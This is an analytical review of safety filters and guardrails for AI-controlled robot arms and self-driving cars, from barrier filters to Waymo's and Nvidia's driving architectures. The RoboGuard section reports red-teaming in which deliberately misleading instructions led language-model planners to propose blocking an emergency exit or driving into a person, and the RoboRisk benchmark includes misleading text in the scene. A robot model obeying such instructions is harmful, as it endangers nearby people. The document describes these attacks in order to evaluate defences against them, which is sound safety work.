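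The filter handles tilting less strictly, only adding a penalty for rotation to the quantity it minimises. This reduces the risk that the program has no solution, but it means the proof covers where a cup of water goes and not whether it stays upright. The arm's median rotation speed was still 75% lower when it held the cup than when it held a dry sponge.

In tests on a real arm, a person steered by remote control, and the researchers measured how much of the time the arm broke at least one limit. These are five of the eight combinations they tried, with five runs each:

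| Held object and scene | No filter | Distance-only filter | Semantic filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry sponge, books | 11.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, books | 70.4% | 65.0% | 0% |
| Cup of water, laptop and books | 59.4% | 41.9% | 0% |
| Lit candle, balloons and paper towel | 50.3% | 49.9% | 0% |
| Knife, balloons and paper towel | 49.1% | 30.9% | 0% |

The distance-only column is good evidence that collision avoidance barely reduces semantic hazards. The zeros in the last column are less informative, because the researchers counted violations of the same limits the filter enforced. The zeros show that the enforcement works, which the barrier theorem already predicts if the joints move at the commanded speeds.

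The language model chooses the limits, and no theorem guarantees that it chooses the right ones. Brunke and colleagues tested this step against a list of just over 50 constraints that they had written themselves. GPT-4o found 99% of them, but only 60% of the constraints it proposed were on the list. Unnecessary constraints are safer than missing ones, since they only restrict the robot's movement. When the researchers asked for every constraint in a single prompt, the model found 78%, and only 29% of its proposals were on the list. They also adjusted the prompt until it was accurate enough on their validation data, so the 99% may be optimistic for objects it has never been tried on. The vision model can also cause errors. If it labels the laptop as a tray, the language model receives the word "tray" and will probably propose no constraints to protect it.

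Their map assumes that nothing moves unless the robot moves it. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) presents CORE, which needs neither a map nor rules in advance. As the robot moves, a vision-language model keeps revising the rules from camera images, so the same hallway can have different limits when crowded and when empty. Barriers then enforce the current rules, with a probabilistic guarantee that allows for errors in perception. But even if the robot locates every person exactly, it can still apply the wrong rule to them.

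### Learning the unsafe set from images

Some harms are hard to describe mathematically. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) study one example, in which a robot arm has to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling them. Writing equations for a soft bag full of loose sweets would be extremely difficult, but anyone can tell from a photo whether the sweets are on the table. Their method, the latent safety filter, learns from such photos.

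The researchers recorded 1,300 runs on the real arm, of which 1,000 were random movements, 150 were careful lifts and 150 were lifts that spilled. They marked the images that showed a spill. From the recordings they trained a world model, a network that compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, called the latent state, and predicts how $z$ will change after each action. They also trained a classifier $\ell(z)$ that is positive for safe images and negative for spills. Then they applied the Hamilton-Jacobi rule to these learned parts:

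$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(z')\right]\right\}$$

where $z'$ is the latent state that the world model predicts after action $a$. The latent state contains far too many numbers for a grid, so another network estimates $V$ by trial and error inside the world model's predictions.

The filter needs $V$ because the classifier alone reacts too late. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, a rule that no distance limit can express. In one 28-step sequence, $V$ turned negative at step 14, when the red blocks were beginning to tip, while the classifier detected failure only at the end, when they had fallen over. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 36% to 20%.

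To get a reliably unsafe controller for the test with the real bag, the researchers trained one on demonstrations in which people lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets inside. On an unsealed bag without the filter, this controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the contents. With the filter, it spilled in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it lost less than 5%. A second controller, trained on good lifts, did equally well with and without the filter.

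No part of this system guarantees what will happen to the real bag. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution would give assurance only within what the training recordings and labels cover. They demonstrated the problem with a simulated car whose world model was trained without any right turns. The filter classified the car as certain to fail wherever only a right turn could save it. This made the filter too cautious, but gaps in the data can also make it too permissive. A world model trained without examples of bags tearing may predict that a hard pull is safe.

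The original filter switches to a separate safety controller when $V$ gets too low. In the later experiment, this often kept the arm from lifting the bag. In their November 2025 paper on that experiment, Nakamura and colleagues attribute the difficulty of making smaller corrections partly to the classifier. The output of a network trained to separate "spilled" from "not spilled" drops sharply at the boundary and is nearly flat everywhere else. A filter that compares possible actions therefore gives almost all of them the same score until just before a spill.

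Their remedy is to penalise steep slopes during training, which needs no extra labels. They prove that a gentle $\ell$ produces a gentle $V$:

$$L_V \le L_\ell \cdot \max\left\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\right\}$$

$L_V$ and $L_\ell$ are the steepest slopes of $V$ and $\ell$, $L_f$ limits how quickly similar states can drift apart, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The theorem requires $\gamma L_f < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $L_f = 1.05$, for example, $V$ is at most 1.8 times as steep as $\ell$. This smoothness makes the filter easier to use, but the theorem doesn't show that any action is safe.

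The experiment suggests that smoothness matters a great deal for finishing the task. The unfiltered controller spilled in 62% of trials. Three filters each prevented every spill in 60 trials, which puts their true spill rates below about 5% for that bag and those starting positions. But removing the slope penalty lowered the correcting filter's safe-success rate from 80% to 38%, no better than the switching filter's.

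### One filter for many rules

Each of these filters guards against one kind of failure, and adding a rule requires new labels and more training. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained one filter that takes the rule as text, such as "avoid the milk box and the wine bottle". The filter gets its latent state from π0.5's image-and-language network, so it is more likely to miss the same hazards as a π0.5 controller.

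The results, from August 2026, are modest. In a simulated task where an arm moves a block past obstacles, the filter lowered the collision rate from 76% to 46%, but task success fell from 100% to 40%. In a wiping task, it lowered collisions from 84% to 72%, but the share of dirt removed fell from 62% to 6%. The filter did respond to the text. In a separate test of the block-moving task, the arm touched the object named in the rule in 26% of runs and an unnamed one in 74%. With objects new to the filter, these figures were 52% and 60%, so naming an object made little difference.

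The filter did better at enforcing the order in which an arm stacks three coloured blocks. The researchers placed a wrong block closest to the gripper, so the arm never followed the order without the filter, but it did in 80% of runs with it. All of these rules concern which object to avoid or grasp, not spilling, heat or sharp edges. Tabbara and colleagues state that the filter doesn't guarantee that the robot will obey any of these rules.

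Extending the method to such hazards would require a judge that can recognise failures of every kind. The researchers tested eleven vision-language models in this role on 500 images, half of which showed a disturbed object. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was the most accurate overall but caught only 56.4% of the failures. RoboBrain2.0-32B caught 85.6% but raised a false alarm on 64.4% of the safe images. For training, the researchers used exact distances from the simulator instead of a vision-language model. The test predates GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released the following month, so it may understate what current models can do.

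### Checking plans before they become movements

Another approach checks the robot's plan, written in words or code, before the robot moves. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system built for a wheeled robot whose planner is a language model. The planner outputs a list of commands, such as "go to region 2".

A second language model, which never receives the user's instructions, writes the constraints. Its input is a short list of general rules, such as not harming anyone, and a map of the places and objects the robot has found so far. Its output is in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, eventually or in a certain order. A rule against entering region 2, for example, becomes

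$$\mathbf{G}\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region}_2)$$

where $\mathbf{G}$ means "always" and $\neg$ means "not". An ordinary program then combines the constraints into an automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states, and steps through the plan one command at a time. If the automaton ends in an accepting state, the robot carries out the plan. Otherwise the program replaces it with one that satisfies the constraints.

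Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the resulting plan satisfies the constraints whatever the planner proposes. As in Brunke and colleagues' filter, a language model supplies the constraints, and the proof covers their enforcement.

The tests of RoboGuard mainly used deliberately misleading instructions, because these reliably make a planner propose harmful actions. The harmful requests included blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. In simulation, the most effective instructions succeeded 92.3% of the time without RoboGuard and 2.3% of the time with it. The rate rose to 5.2% when the attacker could inspect RoboGuard's internal state. The planner still completed every safe task. On the real robot, RoboGuard blocked all 35 harmful requests.

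Given the theorem, the remaining failures must have come from missing or incorrect constraints. In some cases, the second model had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of simulated buildings, harmful requests succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model wrote out its reasoning first and 12.8% of the time when it did not.

RoboGuard also depends on its map. In one real-world test, the robot received a misleading instruction to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and wrote a constraint only after the robot found someone. RoboGuard therefore can't protect a person whom the mapping software misses. Even when the plan is correct, RoboGuard doesn't check how the robot moves, so the rule "never go to region 2" doesn't stop it from hitting someone on the way to region 1.

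### LEASH and RoboRisk

In 2026, researchers began to let general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra control robot arms directly. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LEASH*, present a guardrail for such robots, published in November. It has three gates:

- The task gate checks the user's instruction against the current camera images and can end the task.
- The action gate checks each movement or skill that the planner proposes.
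- The commit gate pauses a longer skill just before the gripper opens or pours, because a release that was safe at the start may no longer be.

Each gate sends the images and a written policy of 13 safety rules to a fast decision model that returns only a safety score between 0 and 1. The gate allows anything that scores above a threshold. The researchers first tried a general-purpose model, but it took about 20 seconds per check, and a task needs ten or more checks.

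When the task is to put a cup of water on a coaster beyond a laptop, for example, LEASH's action gate rejects the direct route and the planner proposes a detour. The commit gate then checks that the cup is above the coaster before the gripper lets go. Every step that judges safety is learned, and the only guarantee is the trivial one that the software won't run an action that a gate has rejected.

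Zhu and colleagues tested it on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. Some tasks are harmful from the start, such as putting a phone in a bowl of water, and others need a safer route. In a third group, something unexpected happens, such as a cat jumping into the laundry basket where the robot is about to drop a dumbbell. The remaining tasks involve misleading text in the scene or facts the robot has to remember, such as an allergy. People judged every run and counted potential harm, so carrying milk over a phone counted as harmful even if nothing spilled.

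| Planner | Setting | Harm rate, alone | Harm rate, with LEASH | Safe success, alone | Safe success, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulation | 11.23% | 0.00% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulation | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulation | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulation | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Real arm | 23.08% | 0.00% | 53.85% | 84.62% |
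| Grok 4.7 | Real arm | 76.92% | 38.46% | 23.08% | 53.85% |

LEASH lowered harm for every planner without lowering safe success. With the two GPT planners in the first rows, it lengthened the average simulated run by only about four seconds. The simulated results are stronger evidence than the real ones, because each real figure comes from 13 runs, and no harm in 13 runs is compatible with a true harm rate of up to about 21%.

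The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the gates. The planner in LEASH was also given the 13 safety rules, while the planners tested on their own were given none, so some of the improvement probably came from the rules. In simulation, the task gate blocked only about half of the harmful instructions, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol refused the rest. A test with the rules but no gates would separate the two effects, but Zhu and colleagues decided that removing components one by one would cost too much.

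The knife handover remains unsolved. On the real arm, four planners completed 11 of the 13 tasks with LEASH and harmed nothing. None of them completed the other two, which were moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing over a small knife. In three of the handover trials, the arm put the knife down far from the hand, which was a sensible way to avoid a blade-first handover but did not get the knife to the person.

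### Is robot safety work guarding the wrong layer?

One criticism of the field is that safety engineers concentrate on stopping robots from bumping into people, which they already know how to do, and leave the foundation model's decisions unchecked. Zhu and colleagues similarly point out that traditional methods can compute a collision-free path that ends with an electronic device in water. The safety of the model's decisions, which Kim and colleagues call decision safety, needs a separate check.

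In *Beyond alignment*, published in *Science Robotics* in April, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) argue that robots need layered guardrails that take context into account, because people can trick AI-enabled robots into unsafe actions. Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026) describes the three lines of defence they propose: explicit written rules for the model, safety checks at several stages of the robot's software, and training data that includes information about safety. Co-author Hamed Hassani said, "Safety can't rest on a single guardrail at the end". Several co-authors also built RoboGuard, a check of the second kind.

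The criticism is correct that a distance filter can't make up for a bad decision, as the candle among the balloons shows, but wrong that collisions are a solved problem. With the filters for VLA models discussed earlier, about 3% to 32% of SafeLIBERO episodes still had a collision. Some of the harm that remained with LEASH also came from collisions. In real trials, GPT-6 Luna and Grok 4.7 both struck the tabletop, and Grok also hit the wrist camera. In simulation, GPT-6 Luna collided with people. A gate that reviews a proposed movement from a few images is poorly suited to catching unsteady motion, which a barrier filter checks for many times per second.

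The decision layer is also harder to guard with a proof. A theorem can show that a robot obeys a definition of harm, but it can't supply the definition, which in the systems above comes from a language model, labelled images or a written policy that another model interprets. Better models should make fewer mistakes at this step, but a lower measured error rate would not guarantee that they make none.

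Defenders of physical limits can reply that these limits restrict the harm a bad decision can cause. A speed cap holds whatever the model outputs, even if its instructions are misleading. An arm with an effective moving mass of 3 kg carries 1.5 joules of kinetic energy at 1 m/s and 0.015 joules at 0.1 m/s. The lower speed cuts the energy of a blow by a factor of 100, even if the model commands the arm to hit someone.

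This reply is convincing when the arm's energy does the damage, but much weaker when the danger is in the object. Half a litre of water at 95°C holds about 125,000 joules more heat than the same water at skin temperature, and a slow arm can pour it over a hand as easily as a fast one. A knife needs little force to cut because its edge concentrates it on a tiny area. For these objects, low speed mainly gives a person more time to move away and a slower semantic check more time to finish.

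The two kinds of protection work best together if the learned part can only add limits. Brunke and colleagues' filter adds its semantic barriers as extra inequalities alongside the ones for collisions and joint limits, so a wrong answer from the language model can stall the robot or leave a semantic hazard unguarded, but it can't remove the collision limits. This design doesn't suit a knife handover, which the robot can complete only if something relaxes the distance limit around the person's hand. Deciding when that is safe requires a kind of judgement that no one can yet prove correct.

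## What do self-driving companies place around their driving models?

Waymo, Nvidia and Mobileye all place a separate safety component around a learned driving model, but only Mobileye has published a proof for its component. From what the companies have described publicly, the designs compare as follows:

| Company | What surrounds the driving model | Proved, rule-based or learned? |
|---|---|---|
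| Mobileye | Formulas for safe distances and required responses | Proved for planning, under stated assumptions |
| Waymo | A layer that checks every planned path | Learned, with physical limits and traffic laws as its criteria |
| Nvidia, with Mercedes-Benz | A second, older-style driving system, and an evaluator that chooses between the two | Second system largely rule-based; evaluator undisclosed |
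| Tesla | A copy of the same network on a second chip | Learned |
| Wayve | A "safety expert sub-system" | Probably learned; details undisclosed |
| Waabi | Unclear; the company stresses that its model is interpretable | Unclear |

### Mobileye's following distance

Mobileye makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Its safety model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), comes from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Like Kalra and Paddock, they thought that counting test miles could never be enough, so they tried to write down what careful driving means and prove that a car does it. They started from five rules:

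1. Don't hit the car in front.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. Don't assume that others will respect your right of way.
4. Be careful where you can't see far.
5. If you can avoid a crash without causing another, do so.

The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when the one in front brakes at 8 m/s², the maximum assumed in RSS. The car behind takes 0.5 seconds to respond. In the worst case, it accelerates at 2 m/s² during that time and then brakes at only 4 m/s².

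- During the response, the car behind covers $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ metres, plus $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times 0.5^2 = 0.25$ metres because it is accelerating. Its speed reaches 21 m/s.
- Braking from 21 m/s takes another $21^2 / (2 \times 4) = 55.125$ metres.
- The car in front stops in $20^2 / (2 \times 8) = 25$ metres.

The gap therefore has to be at least $10 + 0.25 + 55.125 - 25 = 40.375$ metres, or about 40.4. In general,

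$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the largest acceleration during it, $b_{\min}$ is the least braking the rear car will apply and $b_{\max}$ is the most the front car will apply. If the result is negative, the minimum is zero.

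Once the gap becomes too small, RSS allows the car to accelerate at up to $a$ during the response time, then requires it to brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. The proof is by induction over time. Before a car can hit the one in front, the gap must shrink to $d_{\min}$, and from that moment the required braking stops the car in time. Once the gap is safe again, the same argument applies again.

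This is the gripper's braking barrier with one extra term, for the distance the obstacle needs to stop. Like that barrier, it works whatever the driving model outputs. Engineers can also apply it to each nearby car separately and hold the self-driving car to the strictest resulting limit on acceleration. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose their definitions to make this possible. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, that could conflict with braking for the car in front.

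*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checks the following-distance part of RSS using KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. The proof carries over to Python code for use in simulation. This is good evidence that the mathematics is right, but it doesn't cover the software in Mobileye's products.

### What RSS promises

The required gap depends heavily on the assumed numbers. With both cars still at 20 m/s:

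| Change to the assumptions | Required gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 56.5 m |
| The car in front may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| The car in front may stop instantly | 65.4 m |
| The car behind will brake at 6 m/s² or more | 22.0 m |

If the car in front brakes at 10 m/s² when RSS assumed 8, the proof no longer applies. A car following 40.4 metres behind and braking at 4 m/s² would hit it at about 6.3 m/s. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that traffic couldn't flow normally if every car assumed the worst and treated the one ahead as already stationary. They argue that regulators should set RSS's parameters, because these determine what drivers may assume about one another.

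When every assumption holds, RSS guarantees that the car won't *cause* a crash, but not that it will never be in one. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars, can't escape if one of them swerves into it. Ruling out such situations would amount to "staying in the parking lot". If another driver cuts in sharply and brakes, the RSS car must still try to avoid a collision, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will succeed.

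What counts as causing a crash is a human judgement. In Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues based theirs on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. If every road user followed RSS and its assumptions held, there would be no crashes.

The proof also takes the positions and speeds of other cars as given. The paper relies on statistics and redundant sensors to handle sensing errors. Its target is at most one fatality per billion hours of driving, and it claims that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would be enough to check the sensing. A simplified calculation shows how this could be possible. If two sensing systems each missed a dangerous object in one hour out of 32,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss it in about one hour per billion. Showing that each system meets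 that rate takes about 95,000 hours without a miss. But if one miss in a thousand had a cause that affected both systems, such as heavy spray, the combined rate would be at least 30 times higher.

Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes RSS as a set of core safety principles "that don't need to be learned", which work alongside several learned models. RSS therefore gives Mobileye a proved planning rule in a system whose perception is largely learned.

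### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo operates robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its driving model has three main parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data to locate objects quickly. Another is a vision-language model, trained using Google's Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle next to a physically clear lane. The third, the World Decoder, uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate a path for the car.

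In December 2025, Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* described a "separate and rigorous onboard validation layer" that verifies the paths its driving model proposes. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, from August 2026, adds that the layer is itself "AI-based". It checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision.

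Some of these checks could be exact, such as calculating whether a turn needs more grip than the tyres have. Checking whether a path risks a collision is harder, because it requires predicting, for example, where a cyclist will be in three seconds. Waymo lists reinforcement learning and "reasoning inspired by Generative AI" among the layer's techniques, but it hasn't published a proof or an error rate for the layer. A hard backstop can ensure that the car never follows a path the layer has rejected, but not that the layer rejects every dangerous path. Neither post explains what the car does after a rejection, such as whether it brakes or has the model generate another path.

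Waymo calls the layer independent, but this is also uncertain, because the December post lists "signals for trajectory validation" among the World Decoder's outputs. If the layer relies on those signals, it might miss a pedestrian that the decoder misses. A layer that compared the path directly with the lidar data could still detect that something was there. Only Waymo has the data to measure this common-cause problem.

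### Why Waymo rejects pure end-to-end driving

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* that pure end-to-end systems, in which one network turns sensor data directly into steering commands, can't meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale it operates. Even the best models hallucinate, he said, and a car can't undo what it has just done, whereas a chatbot user can ask again. Waymo's August post adds that it is hard to understand how such a system makes its decisions.

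Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, gave a more technical explanation in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Models that reason one token at a time can respond too slowly when something appears from behind a parked car, and they can misjudge where objects are. A company also has to show that its system is safe, which is easier if engineers can test each part on its own. Waymo had tried the simpler design in EMMA, a research model that planned paths directly from camera images, but its researchers found that it was weak at spatial reasoning and needed too much computation for use on the road.

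Waymo also trains its model end to end, so the disagreement is narrower than it sounds. It adjusts all the parts together to reduce errors in the final path. Waymo rejects a single network that has no intermediate results to inspect and no separate check.

Thirumalai's point about hallucination is a good argument for a second check, but it also applies to a check that uses AI. Waymo hasn't published its safety bar or the test results that fell short of it. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt also favour the company with the most driverless miles.

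### Nvidia's two driving systems

Nvidia takes a different approach in the Mercedes-Benz CLA, a car that people can buy. Kani's *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* describes an end-to-end AI system running in parallel with a "classical safety stack", a full set of driving software with separate modules for perceiving the surroundings, predicting what others will do and planning a path. Because the modules are separate, engineers can trace a decision back through them.

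The AI system builds on Alpamayo, Nvidia's family of VLA models for driving, which generate a path and a written explanation for it. Nvidia released these models openly for research. The car runs a smaller network trained to imitate a larger one. When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented the design in January 2026, he justified the second stack by saying that "nobody knows until you drive it forever" whether the AI is perfectly safe.

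Nvidia has described the choice between the two stacks in several ways:

- In Huang's speech, which Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* transcribes, a "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it is confident that Alpamayo can do so safely. Otherwise the car goes back to the classical stack.
- In a diagram from NVIDIA (2025), the AI's plan goes through checks for anomalies and uncertainty and a set of guardrails. The car then follows either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan" from the modular stack.
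- According to RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), Nvidia's Sarah Tariq said that the car picks the safest and most comfortable path, which is usually the AI's.
- Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, explained the guardrails to the journalist Ksenia Se during a test ride. If the AI sees a gap and wants to turn right where a sign forbids turning on red, the classical stack blocks the turn.

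All four descriptions could fit the same system, but they imply different levels of protection. A switch based on confidence doesn't help when the AI is confident and wrong. A car that weighs comfort as well as safety could sometimes choose the less cautious path. A veto based on a traffic rule works regardless of the AI's confidence, as long as the car has read the relevant sign correctly.

None of these accounts gives the thresholds, explains how the evaluator measures confidence, or states whether the evaluator is a neural network. They also don't report how often the classical stack takes over or what happens if neither plan is acceptable.

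The timing of the takeover is just as important, as in the old Simplex design. Suppose the AI is following another car at 20 m/s, and both cars can brake at 8 m/s². With the same 0.5-second response as before, the RSS formula gives a minimum gap of 12.8 metres. The classical stack can take over safely if the AI has left 15 metres, but if it has left only 10 metres and the car ahead brakes hard, even a perfect classical stack may be too late to avoid a collision. Nvidia's descriptions don't mention any check that the classical stack could still avoid one.

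A "classical" stack can also use machine learning. In its general safety report, NVIDIA describes driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once, many of them for perception. If the classical stack relies on similar networks, it applies explicit rules to learned estimates. Both stacks also depend on the same car's sensors. The current CLA has cameras, radar and ultrasonic sensors but no lidar.

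Nvidia also advertises more than 22,000 "platform safety monitors", which detect faults and corrupted results. In an interview with S&P Global, the company compared them to the error-correcting codes in computer memory. They don't check the driving decisions, which can be bad even when the hardware and software are working perfectly.

For now, the CLA's human driver is another fallback, because the car has a Level 2 system, which the driver must supervise and remains responsible for. Soares's *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* describes a planned robotaxi version of the larger S-Class with the same two-stack design. It is meant for Level 4, where the car drives itself within set conditions and can't count on a human to take over, so the rule for choosing between the stacks will matter much more.

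### Tesla's case against modules and rules

Tesla uses one neural network that takes in video from eight cameras, along with other data such as the car's speed and navigation route, and outputs steering and acceleration 36 times per second. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, defended this design in a February talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026). He argued that splitting driving into modules loses important details because each module passes on only a summary. In one of his examples, a car waits for a line of chickens, including a straggler, to cross the road. Engineers wouldn't want to write a separate detector for chicken legs, but a single network can use such details directly from the pixels.

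In another example, a car meets a large puddle and can't follow both a rule against entering the oncoming lane and a rule against driving through puddles. The right choice depends on how far ahead the car can see. This is a strong objection to planning entirely by rules, but a weaker one to a wrapper, which only has to block dangerous actions and can use a more precise rule than a ban. RSS's formula for cars approaching head-on adds both stopping distances. If both cars travel at 20 m/s, with the same response as before, and the car in its proper lane brakes at 4 m/s² and the other at 8 m/s², they need about 103 metres to stop. During three seconds in the oncoming lane, the cars close another 120 metres. A wrapper could therefore allow the detour when the car can see at least 223 metres of clear road.

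Elluswamy also showed a Tesla slowing down as the car ahead began to skid out of the Tesla's path, before that car hit a barrier and could bounce back. A distance rule probably wouldn't have slowed the Tesla that early. In this case the learned model adds safety that a simple wrapper can't, though a car can use both a learned model and a wrapper.

In a June talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy explained that each Tesla car has two chips with separate power supplies, each holding a copy of the networks, and that they "sort of cross check each other". If one chip fails, the other can drive, which protects well against hardware faults. But if both copies receive the same images, they will probably misread them in the same way, so the cross-check does little against errors of judgement.

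The network can also produce other outputs, such as the positions of vehicles and an explanation in words. Engineers use them to find out why the car did something wrong. Elluswamy said in February that Tesla can detach these outputs when the car is driving, so they aren't necessarily a runtime check. Tesla also uses explicit collision checks when it trains the model in simulation. Neither talk describes a separate component that can veto the network's actions on the road, though Tesla may still have one. Its cars do have active-safety features for human drivers, but Elluswamy didn't explain whether those can override the network.

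### Wayve and Waabi

Wayve, a British company, sells driving software to carmakers. Its chief executive, Alex Kendall, said in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that Wayve wants to serve many manufacturers with a single model. Building a separate network for each application would overload the company, he said, so it needs to spread its costs over "one large intelligence".

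Wayve nevertheless seems to have a safety component. Understanding AI noticed a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram but could find no details of how it works. In a 2024 post, Wayve described an "Emergency Reflex" subsystem that it trains partly in simulation and that could use additional kinds of sensor, which suggests that the component is learned. It is unclear whether the component can block the main model's actions or only gives the model information. Carmakers will need an answer soon, since Wayve plans to have its software in cars on sale from 2027. Its investors include Mercedes-Benz and Nvidia, whose joint system has two stacks.

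Waabi, which develops self-driving trucks, describes its system as trained end to end and "fully interpretable". Interpretability helps engineers find the cause of a mistake, and it would make a runtime check easier to build by providing intermediate results to examine. Interpretability alone isn't a runtime check, because something still has to read those results while the truck is moving and be able to stop it.

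### Can crash data show whether the layer works?

Waymo reported in December 2025 that its cars had less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over well over 100 million miles. This is strong evidence about the whole system, which includes the sensors, maps, driving model and validation layer, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

Suppose the cars cause one serious crash per 50 million miles. The driving model might propose a path that would lead to such a crash every 500,000 miles, and the layer might stop 99% of those paths. Or the model might propose one only every 45 million miles, and the layer might stop 10%. The crash record would be the same in both cases, so it can't be used on its own to tell whether the layer is essential, as in the first case, or nearly useless, as in the second.

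Comparing companies also doesn't show whether Waymo's validation layer makes its cars safer. In the June talk, Elluswamy said that people using Tesla's self-driving software are twice as safe as people driving Teslas manually with active safety, over 10 billion miles. That figure covers mostly supervised driving, in which a person can step in, and its baseline differs from Waymo's. Even if the figures were comparable, a better record for Waymo wouldn't show that the validation layer was the reason, because its cars also have lidar, radar and detailed maps.

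The Mercedes CLA got the highest overall score of the 49 models that Euro NCAP, Europe's independent car-safety assessment programme, tested in 2025. The programme assesses crash protection and features such as automatic emergency braking, but it doesn't test whether Nvidia's evaluator chooses the right stack.

A company could measure its layer's contribution from its own logs. If $C$ is the number of crashes caused by paths that the layer allowed, and $R$ is the number of rejected paths that would have caused a crash, the layer's miss rate is

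$$m = \frac{C}{C+R}$$

With 4 such crashes and 396 such rejections, the layer misses 1% of the dangerous paths. The company would also have to count how often the layer brakes for no reason, because that can cause a rear-end crash. Se noticed some phantom braking during the ride in the Mercedes but did not identify which stack caused it.

$R$ is the hard part to estimate because the car never drove the rejected paths. The company has to simulate them, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that a simulator that matches reality for one way of driving may not match it for another. The rejected paths are likely to include the strangest driving the model produces, which makes the simulator harder to trust. Provoking dangerous paths on a closed track, as in the earlier testing example, would give more direct evidence.

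## What do robot makers install, and what do safety standards certify?

Robot makers can buy safety layers ranging from a barrier filter on the robot to cameras around a warehouse that stop a forklift when a worker comes near. Certifiers mainly assess whether such a layer will keep working when a component fails. A layer can pass that assessment and still make the wrong decision, for example if its camera software misses a person.

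### A barrier filter for sale

3Laws, a company in Pasadena, sells the closest commercial equivalent of the filters in the research papers. Its Supervisor sits between the software that plans a robot's movements and the motors, and uses control barrier functions to correct those movements. On robots that use Nav2, an open-source navigation package, engineers replace the standard collision monitor with the Supervisor, according to a vendor's event listing, Eventbrite's *Robotics Conferences and Presentations*.

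The company's chief executive, Andrew Singletary, makes the commercial case for barrier filters in Electronic Design's *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (2025). A traditional safety system triggers an emergency stop, which ends the test without showing what the planning software did wrong. A barrier filter makes a small correction, lets the robot continue and records what the software tried to do. Fewer stops could also save work. If each of 100 robots stops five times a day and a person needs two minutes to restart it, the fleet loses nearly 17 hours of operation daily.

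These arguments come from the vendor, and 3Laws doesn't appear to have published an independent test of the Supervisor on working robots. The best public evidence for its technology comes from the F-16 flights described earlier, in which pilots deliberately tried to break the limits. The US Air Force Test Pilot School took part, but Singletary is the paper's lead author, so that evaluation isn't independent either.

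Singletary and colleagues report several weaknesses. The aircraft bobbed up and down near its altitude limits when the pilot kept pushing against them, and the filter began to intervene well before the altitude floor. Some tests also caused rapid losses of speed, which they suggest preventing with extra limits on the aircraft's angle. The flights are good evidence that the filtering method works on a fast machine with reliable instruments. They didn't test whether a machine can find people with its own sensors, as a warehouse robot must.

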